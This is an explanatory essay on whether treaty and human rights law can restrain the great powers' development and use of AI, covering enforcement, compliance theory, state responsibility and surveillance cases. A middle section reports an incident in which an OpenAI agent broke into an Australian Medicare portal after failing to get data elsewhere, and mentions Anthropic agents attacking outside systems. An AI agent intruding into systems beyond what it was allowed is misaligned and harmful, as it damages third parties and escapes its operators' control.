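# Can international human rights and treaty law constrain the great powers on AI?

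## How international law binds powerful states

International law is the body of rules that states accept as binding in their relations with one another. Most of it comes from treaties, which are written agreements between states, and from custom, which grows out of what states regularly do and regard as law. It includes human rights treaties, arms control agreements and the laws of war, which govern conduct in armed conflict. No legislature or police force stands above states, so they make the rules themselves, interpret most of them and enforce what they can.

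Governments and scholars are asking whether international human rights and treaty law can limit how the great powers, meaning here the United States, China and Russia, develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). The United States and China build nearly all of the most capable AI systems, and all three powers are bringing AI into their armed forces. All three have also left treaties or ignored court rulings they found inconvenient. Whether the law can limit what they do with AI depends first on how it binds any state.

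### Joining and leaving a treaty

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which took effect in 1980, sets out the rules for treaties. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever it is called. Summit declarations and codes of conduct are usually political commitments, which are public promises between governments that create no legal duty.

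A state normally joins a treaty in two steps, signature and ratification. Signing shows an intention to join and creates only a weak interim duty. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose unless it has made clear that it will not join. The state consents to be bound when it ratifies, but the treaty must also have entered into force, usually after a set number of states have ratified it. Decades can pass between the two steps. The U.S. Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1971) records that the United States signed the convention on 24 April 1970 and that the president sent it to the Senate the following year. The Senate has never approved it, but American officials treat much of its content as binding custom.

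A state can also join a treaty with a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes part of the treaty's effect for that state. The Soviet Union joined the Vienna Convention in 1986 and China in 1997, both with a reservation to Article 66, which lets one party take certain disputes to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states. The convention forbids reservations that the treaty in question rules out or that are incompatible with its object and purpose. If China validly excludes a clause, the other parties need not apply it to China, though they must still apply it to each other.

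Customary international law binds states even if they have signed no treaty. *International Law and Cyberspace* (Visek, 2025) describes it as law that develops over time through state practice and *opinio juris*, a state's belief that the law requires what it is doing. A state can exempt itself from a customary rule by objecting persistently while the rule is forming, but it cannot withdraw later. Customary law is weakest when applied to new technology. When governments first discussed cyberspace about twenty-five years ago, Russia questioned whether any law applied there and suggested a new legal regime. According to Visek, it still makes versions of that argument. A great power could do the same with AI by denying that an old rule covers the new conduct and offering to negotiate a new one at its own pace.

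Leaving a treaty is often easy and usually lawful. A state may withdraw under the treaty's own terms or with the consent of all the parties. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and requires twelve months' notice. Arms control treaties typically let a party withdraw on a few months' notice if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. A six-month exit clause therefore binds a government that is determined to leave for only about six months after it gives notice. The great powers have used such clauses more than once.

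Western governments often speak of a "rules-based order", by which they mean something wider than international law. It includes the treaties, courts, institutions, informal standards and habits of restraint that developed after 1945. Critics object that the phrase is vague. At a meeting with American officials in Alaska in March 2021, the Chinese diplomat Yang Jiechi said that China upheld the UN-centred system and international law, and he rejected a "rules-based" order promoted by a small number of countries. Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, has long accused the West of using the phrase to replace law it dislikes. Some critics have no stake in defending Russia or China. John Dugard, a South African international lawyer, argued in 2023 that the United States favours the phrase partly because it has stayed out of several major treaties and cannot easily cite them. The distinction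 matters in practice because a standard that belongs to the "order" but not to the law creates no legal duty.

### Enforcement without a world police force

A state that breaks international law must stop the breach and repair the harm. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, a post by staff of the nonprofit Partnership on AI, lists three ways to compel a state to do so: international courts, countermeasures by the injured state, and a decision of the UN Security Council. Each is limited against a great power. The ICJ can decide a case only if both states have consented to its jurisdiction in some form. The Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, but all three great powers hold a veto.

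The remaining remedy is countermeasures. The articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, allow a state to respond to another state's breach of international law with an act that would otherwise be unlawful. The injured state might, for example, suspend trade concessions it owes the offender, but its response must be proportionate and may not involve force. In practice, how well this works depends on the size of the injured state's economy. A small economy that suspends trade with the United States hurts itself more than it hurts the United States. The United States and China can each do the other serious damage, so if countermeasures can enforce any AI agreement, it is most likely to be one between those two.

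### Why states obey

Given such weak enforcement, it is not obvious why states comply at all, and scholars have given three main answers.

The most sceptical account is Goldsmith and Posner's *The Limits of International Law* (2005), which argues that international law is simply a product of states pursuing their interests and does not pull them towards compliance when their interests point the other way. For example, Washington and Moscow protected each other's diplomats during the Cold War, but each also had an embassy of its own at risk, as the Washington Examiner's review of the book, *Rules For Nations*, explains. On this view, the rule of diplomatic immunity described a shared interest that would have existed without it. The account predicts that a great power will honour an AI treaty for as long as the treaty requires what the power wants to do anyway, or a rival can punish a breach.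 In *The Limits of International Law Fifteen Years Later* (2021), Posner and Goldsmith wrote that the idealistic view they had attacked was "in shambles". They also called their own claim "self-consciously reductive", an attempt to see how much simple assumptions about interest and power could explain.

Andrew Guzman, another American law professor, accepted the premise that states are selfish and rational but rejected the conclusion. His review of the book, *The Promise of International Law* (Guzman 2006), argued that such states can still be constrained in important ways. A state that keeps its word gets better terms in later agreements because others trust it, so a rational government will sometimes give up an immediate gain to protect its reputation for compliance. Reciprocity adds a second reason to comply, since a partner who discovers cheating can stop complying too. On this account,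 a great power complies where others can see what it does and where it needs their cooperation later, and it cheats where neither condition holds. The embassy example fits this account and the sceptics' equally well. The two accounts differ on treaties that require a government to give something up today for a benefit that arrives only over years.

A third group of writers doubts that governments calculate so freely. Louis Henkin's *How Nations Behave* (1968) observed that nearly all nations keep nearly all their obligations nearly all the time, largely out of habit and because breaking rules disrupts relations they value. *The New Sovereignty* (1995), by Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, traced most breaches to ambiguous texts, limited capacity and delay, and argued that the constant need to justify conduct to other governments does more than sanctions to secure compliance. Harold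 Koh's 1997 article in the *Yale Law Journal* described how international rules enter domestic law through lawsuits, legislation and officials' routines, until a state can't break them without breaking its own procedures. Military lawyers' review of targets before a strike is one such routine.

On this account, a great power will seldom openly repudiate a rule and will instead argue that its conduct complies. The three powers should also differ, because domestic absorption depends on courts, legislators or officials who can refuse an order, and these are stronger in the United States than in China or Russia. Even so, an American administration can remove officials and rewrite their instructions. Sceptics reply to Henkin that high compliance may show only that states sign treaties that demand little of them. Statistical studies of this objection have had mixed results.

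### Reciprocity in numbers

A small model shows when a state does better by complying, according to the reciprocity account. Suppose two powers agree to keep a certain kind of AI system out of use. Each gets a payoff of 3 in every period when both comply. A state that secretly cheats while the other complies gets 5. If the other side catches the cheat, the deal collapses for good and each gets 1 per period from then on. The chance of catching a cheat in any period is *p*. A payoff one period away is worth *d* times the same payoff today, where *d* is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

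Complying for ever is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² and so on, which sums to 3/(1 − *d*).

Call the value of cheating *V*. The cheat collects 5 now. With probability 1 − *p* nobody notices, and next period the state is back in the same position, worth *V*. With probability *p* the deal collapses, and a payoff of 1 in every later period is worth 1/(1 − *d*). So:

*V* = 5 + *d*[(1 − *p*)*V* + *p*/(1 − *d*)]

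Solving for *V* gives:

*V* = [5 + *dp*/(1 − *d*)] / [1 − *d*(1 − *p*)]

Compliance is at least as good as cheating when 3/(1 − *d*) ≥ *V*. Multiplying out gives 3(1 − *d* + *dp*) ≥ 5(1 − *d*) + *dp*, which reduces to:

*p* ≥ (1 − *d*)/*d*

A patient state (*d* = 0.9) does better by complying if the chance of detection is at least about 0.11 per period. For an impatient state (*d* = 0.6), the chance must be at least about 0.67. If monitoring catches a cheat one time in five, the patient state complies, because it gets 30 from complying and about 24.3 from cheating. The impatient state cheats, because it gets 7.5 from complying and about 10.2 from cheating. Below *d* = 0.5, even certain detection is not enough, because one period's gain outweighs everything the state loses later.

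The reputational damage Guzman describes lowers the payoff after collapse. If an exposed cheat also loses other agreements, so that it gets 0 per period instead of 1, the thresholds fall to about 0.07 and 0.44.

Cooperation is harder to sustain, however, in a race that one side might win outright. The factor *d* reflects both patience and the chance that the game goes on. After a decisive victory, the winner no longer needs the loser's cooperation and the loser can no longer punish, so the future benefits of the bargain disappear. Suppose *d* would be 0.9 in a stable rivalry, but each period now brings a one-in-three chance that somebody wins. The effective figure is then 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6, and the detection rate that a treaty needs rises from 0.11 to 0.67. If cheating also improves a state's own odds of winning, the gain from cheating exceeds 5 and the threshold rises further. A government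 that expects the race to end in disaster for both sides would put that gain below 5, perhaps below 3, in which case it has no reason to cheat at all. Whether a treaty can hold therefore depends heavily on what leaders believe about advanced AI. The model also leaves out false alarms, which can destroy a bargain that nobody broke.

### Responsibility for private companies

Private companies build most advanced AI, and treaties bind states. The law connects the two in two ways.

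Attribution means treating someone's conduct as the state's own. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. The articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice has said that in many respects they reflect customary international law. They attribute to a state the acts of its organs, such as ministries and armies, and of bodies that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority. They also attribute private conduct that the state instructs, directs or controls, or that it afterwards acknowledges and adopts as its own.

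It is hard to prove that a state controls a group closely enough to be responsible for its conduct. In the 1980s Nicaragua argued that the United States was responsible for everything done by the contras, the rebels it was backing. The ICJ held the United States responsible for its own support, and for contra acts only in particular instances where it had taken part and given directions. General support for the contras and their dependence on it were not enough. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later applied a looser standard of "overall control", though to a different legal question. Under either standard, a defence contract does not by itself make a government responsible for an AI company's conduct.

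The other is due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not harm other states. The state is responsible for its own failure to act, so there is no need to attribute the company's conduct to it. The duty goes back to a dispute over a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes damaged land in Washington State. An arbitral tribunal ordered Canada to pay $78,000 in 1938. In 1941 it ruled, in a passage reproduced by the environmental law portal InforMEA, that no state may permit its territory to be used in a way that causes injury by fumes in another's, provided the case is "of serious consequence" and the evidence is "clear and convincing".

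The ICJ stated the principle more broadly in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949. Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters, and forty-five officers and sailors died, according to the ICJ's summary. No peacetime treaty required Albania to give warning. The court relied instead on general principles, including every state's obligation not to "knowingly" let its territory be used for acts against the rights of others (IILJ, *Summary of and extract from Corfu Channel Case United Kingdom v. Albania*, 2016). Both disputes reached a judge because both governments had agreed to adjudication. Even so, Albania did not settle the damages until the 1990s.

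In a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the ICJ restated the duty to prevent significant harm. A state is responsible if it failed to take all the measures within its power to prevent such harm, including regulating private actors, but not merely because harm occurs. An injured state can establish a breach without showing damage, but to win reparation it must prove a "sufficiently direct and certain" causal link between the breach and its injury. Advisory opinions are not binding, and this one concerned the environment.

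Whether the duty of due diligence extends to software is contested. Britain, Canada, Israel and New Zealand have described due diligence in cyberspace as a voluntary norm, according to *Due diligence*, a reference page from CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia. France, Germany and Japan are among the states that treat it as binding. Kenny (2023), a research fellow at the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, finds too little state practice to support a binding rule. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues instead from the right to life. Human rights bodies already require states to act against threats to life such as natural disasters and disease, and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights has extended responsibility to serious environmental harm that crosses borders. On that reasoning, a state must already regulate AI development on its territory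 that threatens lives abroad. This extension is plausible, but no great power has accepted it.

### The Medicare portal breach

An incident in June 2026 shows how these rules work on a real AI system. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had asked an internal AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in Australia's parliament to reconstruct what happened next. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said its review found no sign that the agent had accessed patient records.

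The breach took place on 18 June, American time. Stone (2026) recounts in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* that OpenAI discovered it 54 days later and waited another 30 days to tell Australia. It emailed an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, where the message went unnoticed for more than a day.

On the known facts, the intrusion cannot be attributed to the United States. OpenAI is not an organ of the American government. The Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* points out that nobody has suggested Washington ordered the intrusion. OpenAI does not appear to have ordered it either, and Washington has not adopted the act as its own.

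Due diligence gives Australia a better argument, but still a weak one. Australia would have to show that the duty applies in cyberspace at all, that American officials knew or should have known of the risk, and that reasonable regulation would have prevented the breach. Just Security says only that the duty "arguably" covers AI agents, and notes that responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harm, while harm from an agent's unpredictable act may not be foreseeable. The damage was also slight, and a tribunal that followed *Trail Smelter* would require serious consequences. Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, called the incident "completely unacceptable" but its direct implications minor. A later case could go differently, because a government will find it harder to argue that such harm was unforeseeable after several similar episodes. The Lowy Institute article reports that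 Anthropic, another American AI company, caught its own agents attacking outside systems in August.

Australia turned to domestic law, announcing in November a dedicated AI safety regulator with power to penalise companies that do not report incidents quickly (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, 2026). A review for the government also suggested a criminal offence for developers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct. Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law. The regulator's powers and the proposed offence both apply to companies. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) finds the same gap across the field: work on preventing AI harm has advanced further than work on who pays when the harm crosses a border, and rivalry between states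 makes a shared compensation scheme harder to build.

### Four tests

An AI rule can fail to restrain a great power at several points, and success at one does not make up for failure at another. The same four tests apply to every case below.

1. Does a rule cover the conduct? A duty that clearly applies to smoke or sea mines may leave room for argument about software.
2. Does the rule bind the state? A signature without ratification does not make a treaty binding, and neither does a political commitment. A reservation or a withdrawal may have removed the duty.
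3. Can others detect a breach? This is *p* in the model. It depends on verification, meaning the inspections, data exchanges and technical monitoring by which states check on each other. Australia learned of the Medicare intrusion only because the company responsible sent an email.
4. Does a breach cost the state anything? The cost may come from retaliation, from lost cooperation elsewhere or from courts and officials at home. A fine on a company counts only so far as its government loses something too.

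## Human rights treaties and state surveillance with AI

The UN adopted the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*, the main treaty on what a government may do to people under its authority, in 1966, decades before modern AI. The covenant took effect in 1976 and obliges its more than 170 parties to respect a list of basic freedoms. It mentions no particular technology, so it applies to a facial recognition camera as well as to a police officer taking notes.

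### What the Covenant requires

Four articles of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights matter most when a state uses AI to watch, sort or silence people. Article 17 forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy, home and correspondence. Article 19 protects free expression, including the freedom to seek and receive information, so it covers automated censorship. Article 21 protects peaceful assembly. Article 26 forbids discrimination, which becomes an issue when software treats an ethnic group as a risk factor or works worse on some faces. In 2019 the American standards agency NIST found that many face-matching algorithms produced false matches for Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as for white faces.

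A government may restrict privacy, expression and assembly if the restriction meets the requirements of legality, necessity and proportionality. Legality means a published law authorises the measure and is precise enough for people to foresee when it applies. Necessity means the measure serves an accepted aim, such as public safety, and no milder measure would achieve it. Proportionality means the harm to people's rights does not outweigh the benefit. Articles 19 and 21 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights explicitly require necessity. The Human Rights Committee, the eighteen independent experts who monitor the Covenant, reads the same requirements into the word "arbitrary" in Article 17.

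A hypothetical example shows how the test applies to facial recognition. Suppose cameras compare 5 million metro passengers a day with a list of wanted people, and wrongly match one innocent passenger in 10,000, producing about 500 false alerts a day. If 100 wanted people also pass and the cameras recognise 90 of them, only 90 of the 590 alerts are correct, or about 15 per cent. A government might defend that many false alerts when hunting a bomber, but hardly when looking for people with unpaid fines. Better software would reduce the false alerts, but it would not help people whom police had put on the list for holding a placard.

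UN bodies have already applied the test to protests. The Human Rights Committee stated in 2020 that facial recognition can violate the privacy of people in a crowd even though they are in public. A report by the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights that year discouraged its use at peaceful assemblies except where there were concrete signs of serious crime. Neither document is binding, but there is little doubt that the Covenant covers AI surveillance.

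### Which powers the Covenant binds

Russia has the fewest legal excuses. The Soviet Union ratified the Covenant in 1973 and in 1991 accepted a protocol that lets individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee, and Russia inherited both commitments. The Committee's findings do not have the force of a judgment, but Russians used to have a stronger remedy under the European Convention on Human Rights, a regional treaty whose court issues rulings that bind its members. The Council of Europe, the 46-member organisation behind that treaty, expelled Russia after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia's membership ended on 16 March 2022, and it ceased to be a party to the convention on 16 September 2022, according to the Council's *Execution of the European Court of Human Rights' Judgments*.

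The United States ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992 with a declaration that its main articles are not self-executing, so nobody can enforce them in an American court unless Congress passes a law giving them effect. In March 2025, Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to search foreign students' social media for grounds to revoke their visas. Article 19 of the Covenant protects those students' freedom of expression while they are on American soil. But the federal judge who ruled that September against the wider policy of deporting non-citizens for pro-Palestinian speech relied on the First Amendment to the US Constitution.

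The United States also disputes that the Covenant applies abroad. Article 2 protects individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction", and American lawyers read the "and" as requiring both. The Human Rights Committee holds that the Covenant also protects anyone over whom a state has power or effective control, and the ICJ has applied it to a state's conduct outside its own territory. In 2010 Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, urged the government to give up its reading, but it did not. Even the Committee's test is hard to apply to electronic spying, because an agency that taps a cable has no physical control over the people whose messages it reads.

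China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 but has never ratified it, so it has only a signatory's weak interim duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. The Covenant does apply in Hong Kong, because Britain had extended it there and China agreed to keep it in force. On the mainland, China must comply with the narrower treaties it has ratified, including the conventions against racial discrimination and torture, but it excluded the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice when it joined those two.

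The Covenant is much harder to leave than an arms control treaty because it has no exit clause. When North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1997, the Human Rights Committee concluded that the drafters had deliberately left one out and that no party could withdraw.

A government can still refuse to cooperate with the monitors. The Human Rights Committee has no inspectors and relies on governments' own reports, individual complaints and evidence from campaign groups. The UN Human Rights Council (47 elected states) runs a separate universal periodic review, in which other governments question each state about its record every four to five years. Russia took part in its latest review in November 2023 and China in January 2024.

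The United States no longer takes part in the UN Human Rights Council's reviews of countries' rights records. It withdrew from the Council in 2025, missed its review that November and stayed away again on 10 November 2026. A State Department spokesperson quoted in ABC News' *The US to become first nation to fully shun* (2026) said that the government gave "no credibility to the agency". Israel had skipped its review in January 2013 but attended later that year. No country had missed twice before, and Human Rights Watch's *US Failure to Undergo UN Rights Review Should Not be Tolerated* (2026) called the US record unprecedented. The Council cannot review an absent state, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Skips U.N. Human Rights Review for Second Straight Year* (2026) reported that the UN had put off its response until early 2027. The boycott breaches no treaty, because the review rests on a General Assembly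 resolution, but it deprives other governments of one of their few chances to question Washington publicly about surveillance.

### Facial recognition in the Moscow metro

On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who faced up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. Police monitoring the internet found pictures of the ride on a public Telegram channel. The pictures did not name him, but the police identified him within two days. They arrested him at a metro station on 30 August. He said officers there told him that facial recognition cameras had identified him. Russian law requires a solo protester to notify the authorities in advance if he uses a "quickly (de)assembled object". A Moscow court ruled that the cardboard figure was such an object because it had a prop, and fined him 20,000 roubles (about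 €283).

In *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights first had to decide whether the police had used facial recognition. Russian law did not require officers to record its use, and the government ignored the Court's question about it. The Court inferred that the police had used it, because they had identified Glukhin so quickly and nobody offered another explanation. The government had also cited a decree on recognition cameras in the metro as part of its legal basis. The inference matters for the detection test because people can rarely prove that an algorithm singled them out, so a court that demanded direct proof would seldom hear such a case.

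The Court had "strong doubts" that Russian law was precise enough. The law let police process biometric data in connection with any judicial proceedings, set no limits on whom they could target and provided no supervision. But the Court decided the case on whether processing Glukhin's data was necessary. The judges held that live facial recognition needs the highest level of justification. Glukhin had committed a minor offence that harmed nobody, and the data revealed his political opinions. They found unanimously that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression, and awarded him €9,800 in damages and €6,400 in costs.

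The judgment does not forbid facial recognition. The Court stressed that it was ruling only on how police had processed Glukhin's own data. Cocito (2024) points out in *Glukhin v. Russia* that police may still be able to use the technology if detailed rules and adequate safeguards govern it. A government could therefore keep its cameras and comply by writing better rules.

Russia did not do even that. The Court could hear the case because the arrest came before Russia's exit, but the Russian government had stopped corresponding with it in March 2022. That June, Russia adopted a law against carrying out the Court's judgments that took effect after 15 March. Police use of facial recognition then spread. In *Stalker state*, OVD-Info, a Russian group that tracks political arrests, counted at least 595 uses against dissenters by August 2023, including 141 "preventive" detentions.

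Russian authorities also began using facial recognition to enforce conscription. In October 2025 The Moscow Times' *Moscow Using Facial Recognition to Detain Men Challenging Military Conscription* relayed a rights group's account of a 19-year-old whom police detained in the metro while he was contesting his draft order. Kyiv Post's *Russia Tracks Draft Dodgers by Camera* (2026) describes the cameras as one of several measures that have made it harder to avoid service. According to Vesti.ru's *Собянин сообщил о 30 тысячах задержанных благодаря системе распознавания лиц*, Moscow's mayor, Sergei Sobyanin, said in August 2026 that a system called Sfera now covered major transport sites in 60 regions and had led to the detention of more than 30,000 people on the federal wanted list in a year. Many may be ordinary criminal suspects, but people outside the police cannot check.

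The Court had more influence while Russia was a member. After it ruled in 2009 that Russia routinely failed to pay what its own courts had ordered, Russia passed a law to compensate the victims. The Council of Europe credits the convention with an "undeniable positive impact" on the Russian legal system before the expulsion. The war in Ukraine ended that influence, which had depended on the Kremlin's wish to stay in the Council.

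### Predictive policing in Xinjiang

Xinjiang, in north-western China, is home to most of the country's Uyghurs, a largely Muslim people. Police there built a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combined data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits and produced lists of people to investigate. Human Rights Watch's 2019 report *China's Algorithms of Repression* analysed the mobile app that officers used with the platform. The app prompted officers to record details including blood type and electricity use, and it flagged people for behaviour such as avoiding the front door or seldom socialising with neighbours. Much of the sorting appears to have followed simple if-then rules, so later AI could make such a system far more capable.

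Leaked police documents, published in November 2019 by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, show that the platform flagged 24,412 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the government's term for detention camps, and placed 706 in criminal detention.

Such a system would be very hard to reconcile with Articles 17 and 26 of the Covenant, but China has not ratified it. China is bound by the convention against racial discrimination, and the committee that monitors that convention raised the mass detentions in August 2018. The UN struggled to establish the facts. *Breaking down the UN's Xinjiang report*, by the Geneva-based rights group ISHR, recounts that Michelle Bachelet, then the UN human rights chief, asked for unrestricted access to Xinjiang in September 2018 and reported no progress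 three years later. She visited in May 2022, but under conditions that ruled out an independent investigation.

The UN human rights office (OHCHR 2022) published its assessment of Xinjiang on 31 August 2022, minutes before High Commissioner Michelle Bachelet's term ended. The office relied mainly on interviews, satellite images and official Chinese documents, including leaked ones, and concluded that the arbitrary and discriminatory detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims "may constitute" crimes against humanity. China dismissed the assessment as disinformation. Researchers can evidently detect abuses on this scale without the state's consent, but a state that keeps investigators out can still dispute their findings.

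The United States, Britain and other mostly Western governments then asked the Human Rights Council only to hold a debate on the assessment. On 6 October 2022 the Council refused by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions. It had voted down such a proposal only once before. Several states that voted no, including Indonesia, Pakistan and Qatar, have Muslim majorities and close economic ties with China.

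China did face some penalties elsewhere. In October 2019 the United States restricted exports to 28 Chinese organisations over abuses in Xinjiang, including the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii. In 2021 it joined the EU, Britain and Canada in sanctioning Chinese officials. But the United States was also restricting Chinese technology for strategic reasons, which made it easy for China to present the measures as an attempt to hold it back. Outside pressure may have had an effect, since China announced in December 2019 that everyone in the camps had "graduated", and journalists later found that some camps had closed. But in August 2024 the UN human rights office said that many of the problematic laws and policies remained in place.

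### European data and American surveillance

Edward Snowden, a former US National Security Agency contractor, revealed in 2013 how much foreign internet traffic American agencies collected. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained that Facebook was sending his data to the United States, where those agencies could access it. EU law lets companies send personal data to a foreign country only if the data has protection there essentially equivalent to the EU's own. Under this rule, the EU's Court of Justice struck down two arrangements for transfers to the United States, Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020 (WilmerHale, *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*, 2025).

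The 2020 judgment, known as *Schrems II*, applied the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, but its reasoning resembles the Covenant test. The judges found that American law did not limit surveillance of foreigners to what was strictly necessary. Europeans also had no independent tribunal to complain to, because Privacy Shield offered only an ombudsperson in the State Department who could not give the intelligence agencies binding orders.

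The Court had no authority over those agencies, but European regulators could order companies to stop sending data to the United States. Meta warned investors that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Europe. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined the company €1.2 billion and ordered it to suspend the transfers.

By then the American government had changed its rules. In October 2022 President Biden signed Executive Order 14086, which limits electronic spying to listed objectives and requires it to be necessary and proportionate. The order also led to a new Data Protection Review Court. A European who suspects unlawful surveillance can complain through a national data protection authority without showing that an agency collected their data. A civil liberties officer in the US intelligence community investigates, and the complainant can appeal to a panel of three judges from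 outside the government. A special advocate with access to secret material presents the complainant's side, and the panel's decisions bind the agencies. However, the complainant receives only a standard notice that the panel either found no violation or ordered a remedy, with no indication of which.

The European Commission accepted the reform in July 2023 and approved a third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul it. Allioui (2025), in *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*, notes that Latombe sued in a personal capacity, although he sits on the board of France's data protection authority. The judges dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. They accepted that the review court was sufficiently independent, and that its oversight after bulk collection was enough even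 though no judge approves the collection beforehand.

Latombe also objected that the framework omits the right not to be subject to automated decisions, which matters more as AI takes over such decisions. According to Baker McKenzie's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework*, the judges found no defect, because EU data law already governs most of the American companies concerned and American law has its own protections in fields such as credit and employment.

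Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice of the European Union on 31 October 2025. According to the notice the court published, he is asking it to annul the Commission's decision outright. The appeal does not suspend the framework, so companies could still rely on it at the start of 2026.

### Why Washington moved and the others did not

The strength of the legal duty does not explain these outcomes. The European Convention bound Russia when its police arrested Glukhin, whereas EU law has never bound the United States. Russia owed Glukhin €16,200 but could ignore the judgment with little consequence, because it had already left the organisation that might have pressed it to pay. China had enough support in the Council to prevent even a debate. Europe, however, could withhold something American companies needed, so some of the largest had reason to press their government for a solution. Europe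 also made modest demands, asking for limits on foreign surveillance and a complaints procedure rather than an end to the surveillance.

Economic pressure does not always work. In May 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million because the company had not shown that European data accessible from China had protection equivalent to the EU's, but China has not offered Europeans anything like the American review court. China's government depends less than the US government on companies that sell services in Europe, and independent review of security agencies would be a far greater concession for a one-party state. The American reform probably needed both the threat to data flows and a government that already accepted some outside review of its intelligence agencies.

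The American change was arguably shallow. The new limits rest on an executive order, which a president can revoke. The agencies may still collect data in bulk, and complainants never learn whether anyone spied on them. In 2024 Congress renewed Section 702, the surveillance law at issue in *Schrems II*, and widened the range of companies that must assist. In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving it without a quorum. The Commission had relied on the board's reviews. The General Court did not consider the removals because it judged the framework as it stood in July 2023. Nash (2025) argues in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe* that the ruling left the arrangement politically fragile and vulnerable to shifts in Washington.

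These objections show that the reform may not last and that nobody outside the agencies can tell whether they now collect less. But the order gives foreigners a procedure and a binding remedy that they did not have before 2022, and revoking it would put the data flows at risk again. Some American officials, by contrast, complain that because EU law leaves national security largely to the member states, the Court of Justice can hold American agencies to standards that it cannot always apply to European ones.

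### Duties for the companies

The Human Rights Committee reads the Covenant as requiring states to protect people against abuses by private parties, including the companies that build these systems. The Human Rights Council unanimously endorsed the *UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* in 2011. Under these principles, which are only a political commitment, companies themselves should also respect human rights wherever they operate. A company that sells facial recognition to a police force, for example, should investigate how the police will use it, act to prevent abuses and help provide a remedy if it has contributed to harm.

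In 2014 the UN Human Rights Council voted to negotiate a binding treaty on business and human rights. China and Russia voted in favour, while the United States and the Council's EU members voted against. Negotiators have met annually for more than ten years without agreeing on a text, and a treaty that the United States did not join would not bind the home state of many leading AI companies. The EU adopted its own law in 2024 requiring very large companies to check for human rights abuses in their operations and supply chains, but soon began to narrow it.

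UN human rights bodies have continued to apply existing law to AI. In 2021 Michelle Bachelet, then UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for a moratorium on AI systems that seriously threaten human rights, including facial recognition in public spaces, until adequate safeguards exist. In June 2025 the UN's expert group on business and human rights reported on how the Guiding Principles apply when governments and companies buy and use AI. Her call and the group's report are only recommendations. The Council of Europe adopted the first binding treaty on AI and human rights two years after it expelled Russia.

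## The Council of Europe convention on AI

The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is the first binding international treaty devoted to AI. The organisation's member governments adopted it on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. The United States signed that day, under President Biden, but has not ratified it. Russia and China have not signed. The convention does not yet bind anyone, because it needs five ratifications and had only two in late November 2026.

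### What a party must do

The convention covers AI systems from design to retirement. It takes its definition of an AI system from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies: a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. In the text that the Council of Europe (2024) published, the main duties are these:

- Articles 4 and 5 require a party to keep AI activities consistent with its human rights obligations, and to try to stop AI from undermining democratic institutions, including independent courts.
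- Articles 7 to 13 contain principles for each party to apply through its own legal system, among them transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability.
- Articles 14 and 15 provide remedies and safeguards where a system significantly affects human rights. The party must see that someone documents the system and its use, that affected people get enough information to contest a decision, and that they can complain to a competent authority.
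- Article 16 requires a party to assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, with testing before first use where appropriate.

The documentation duty would have helped the judges in the Glukhin case, who had to infer that police had used facial recognition.

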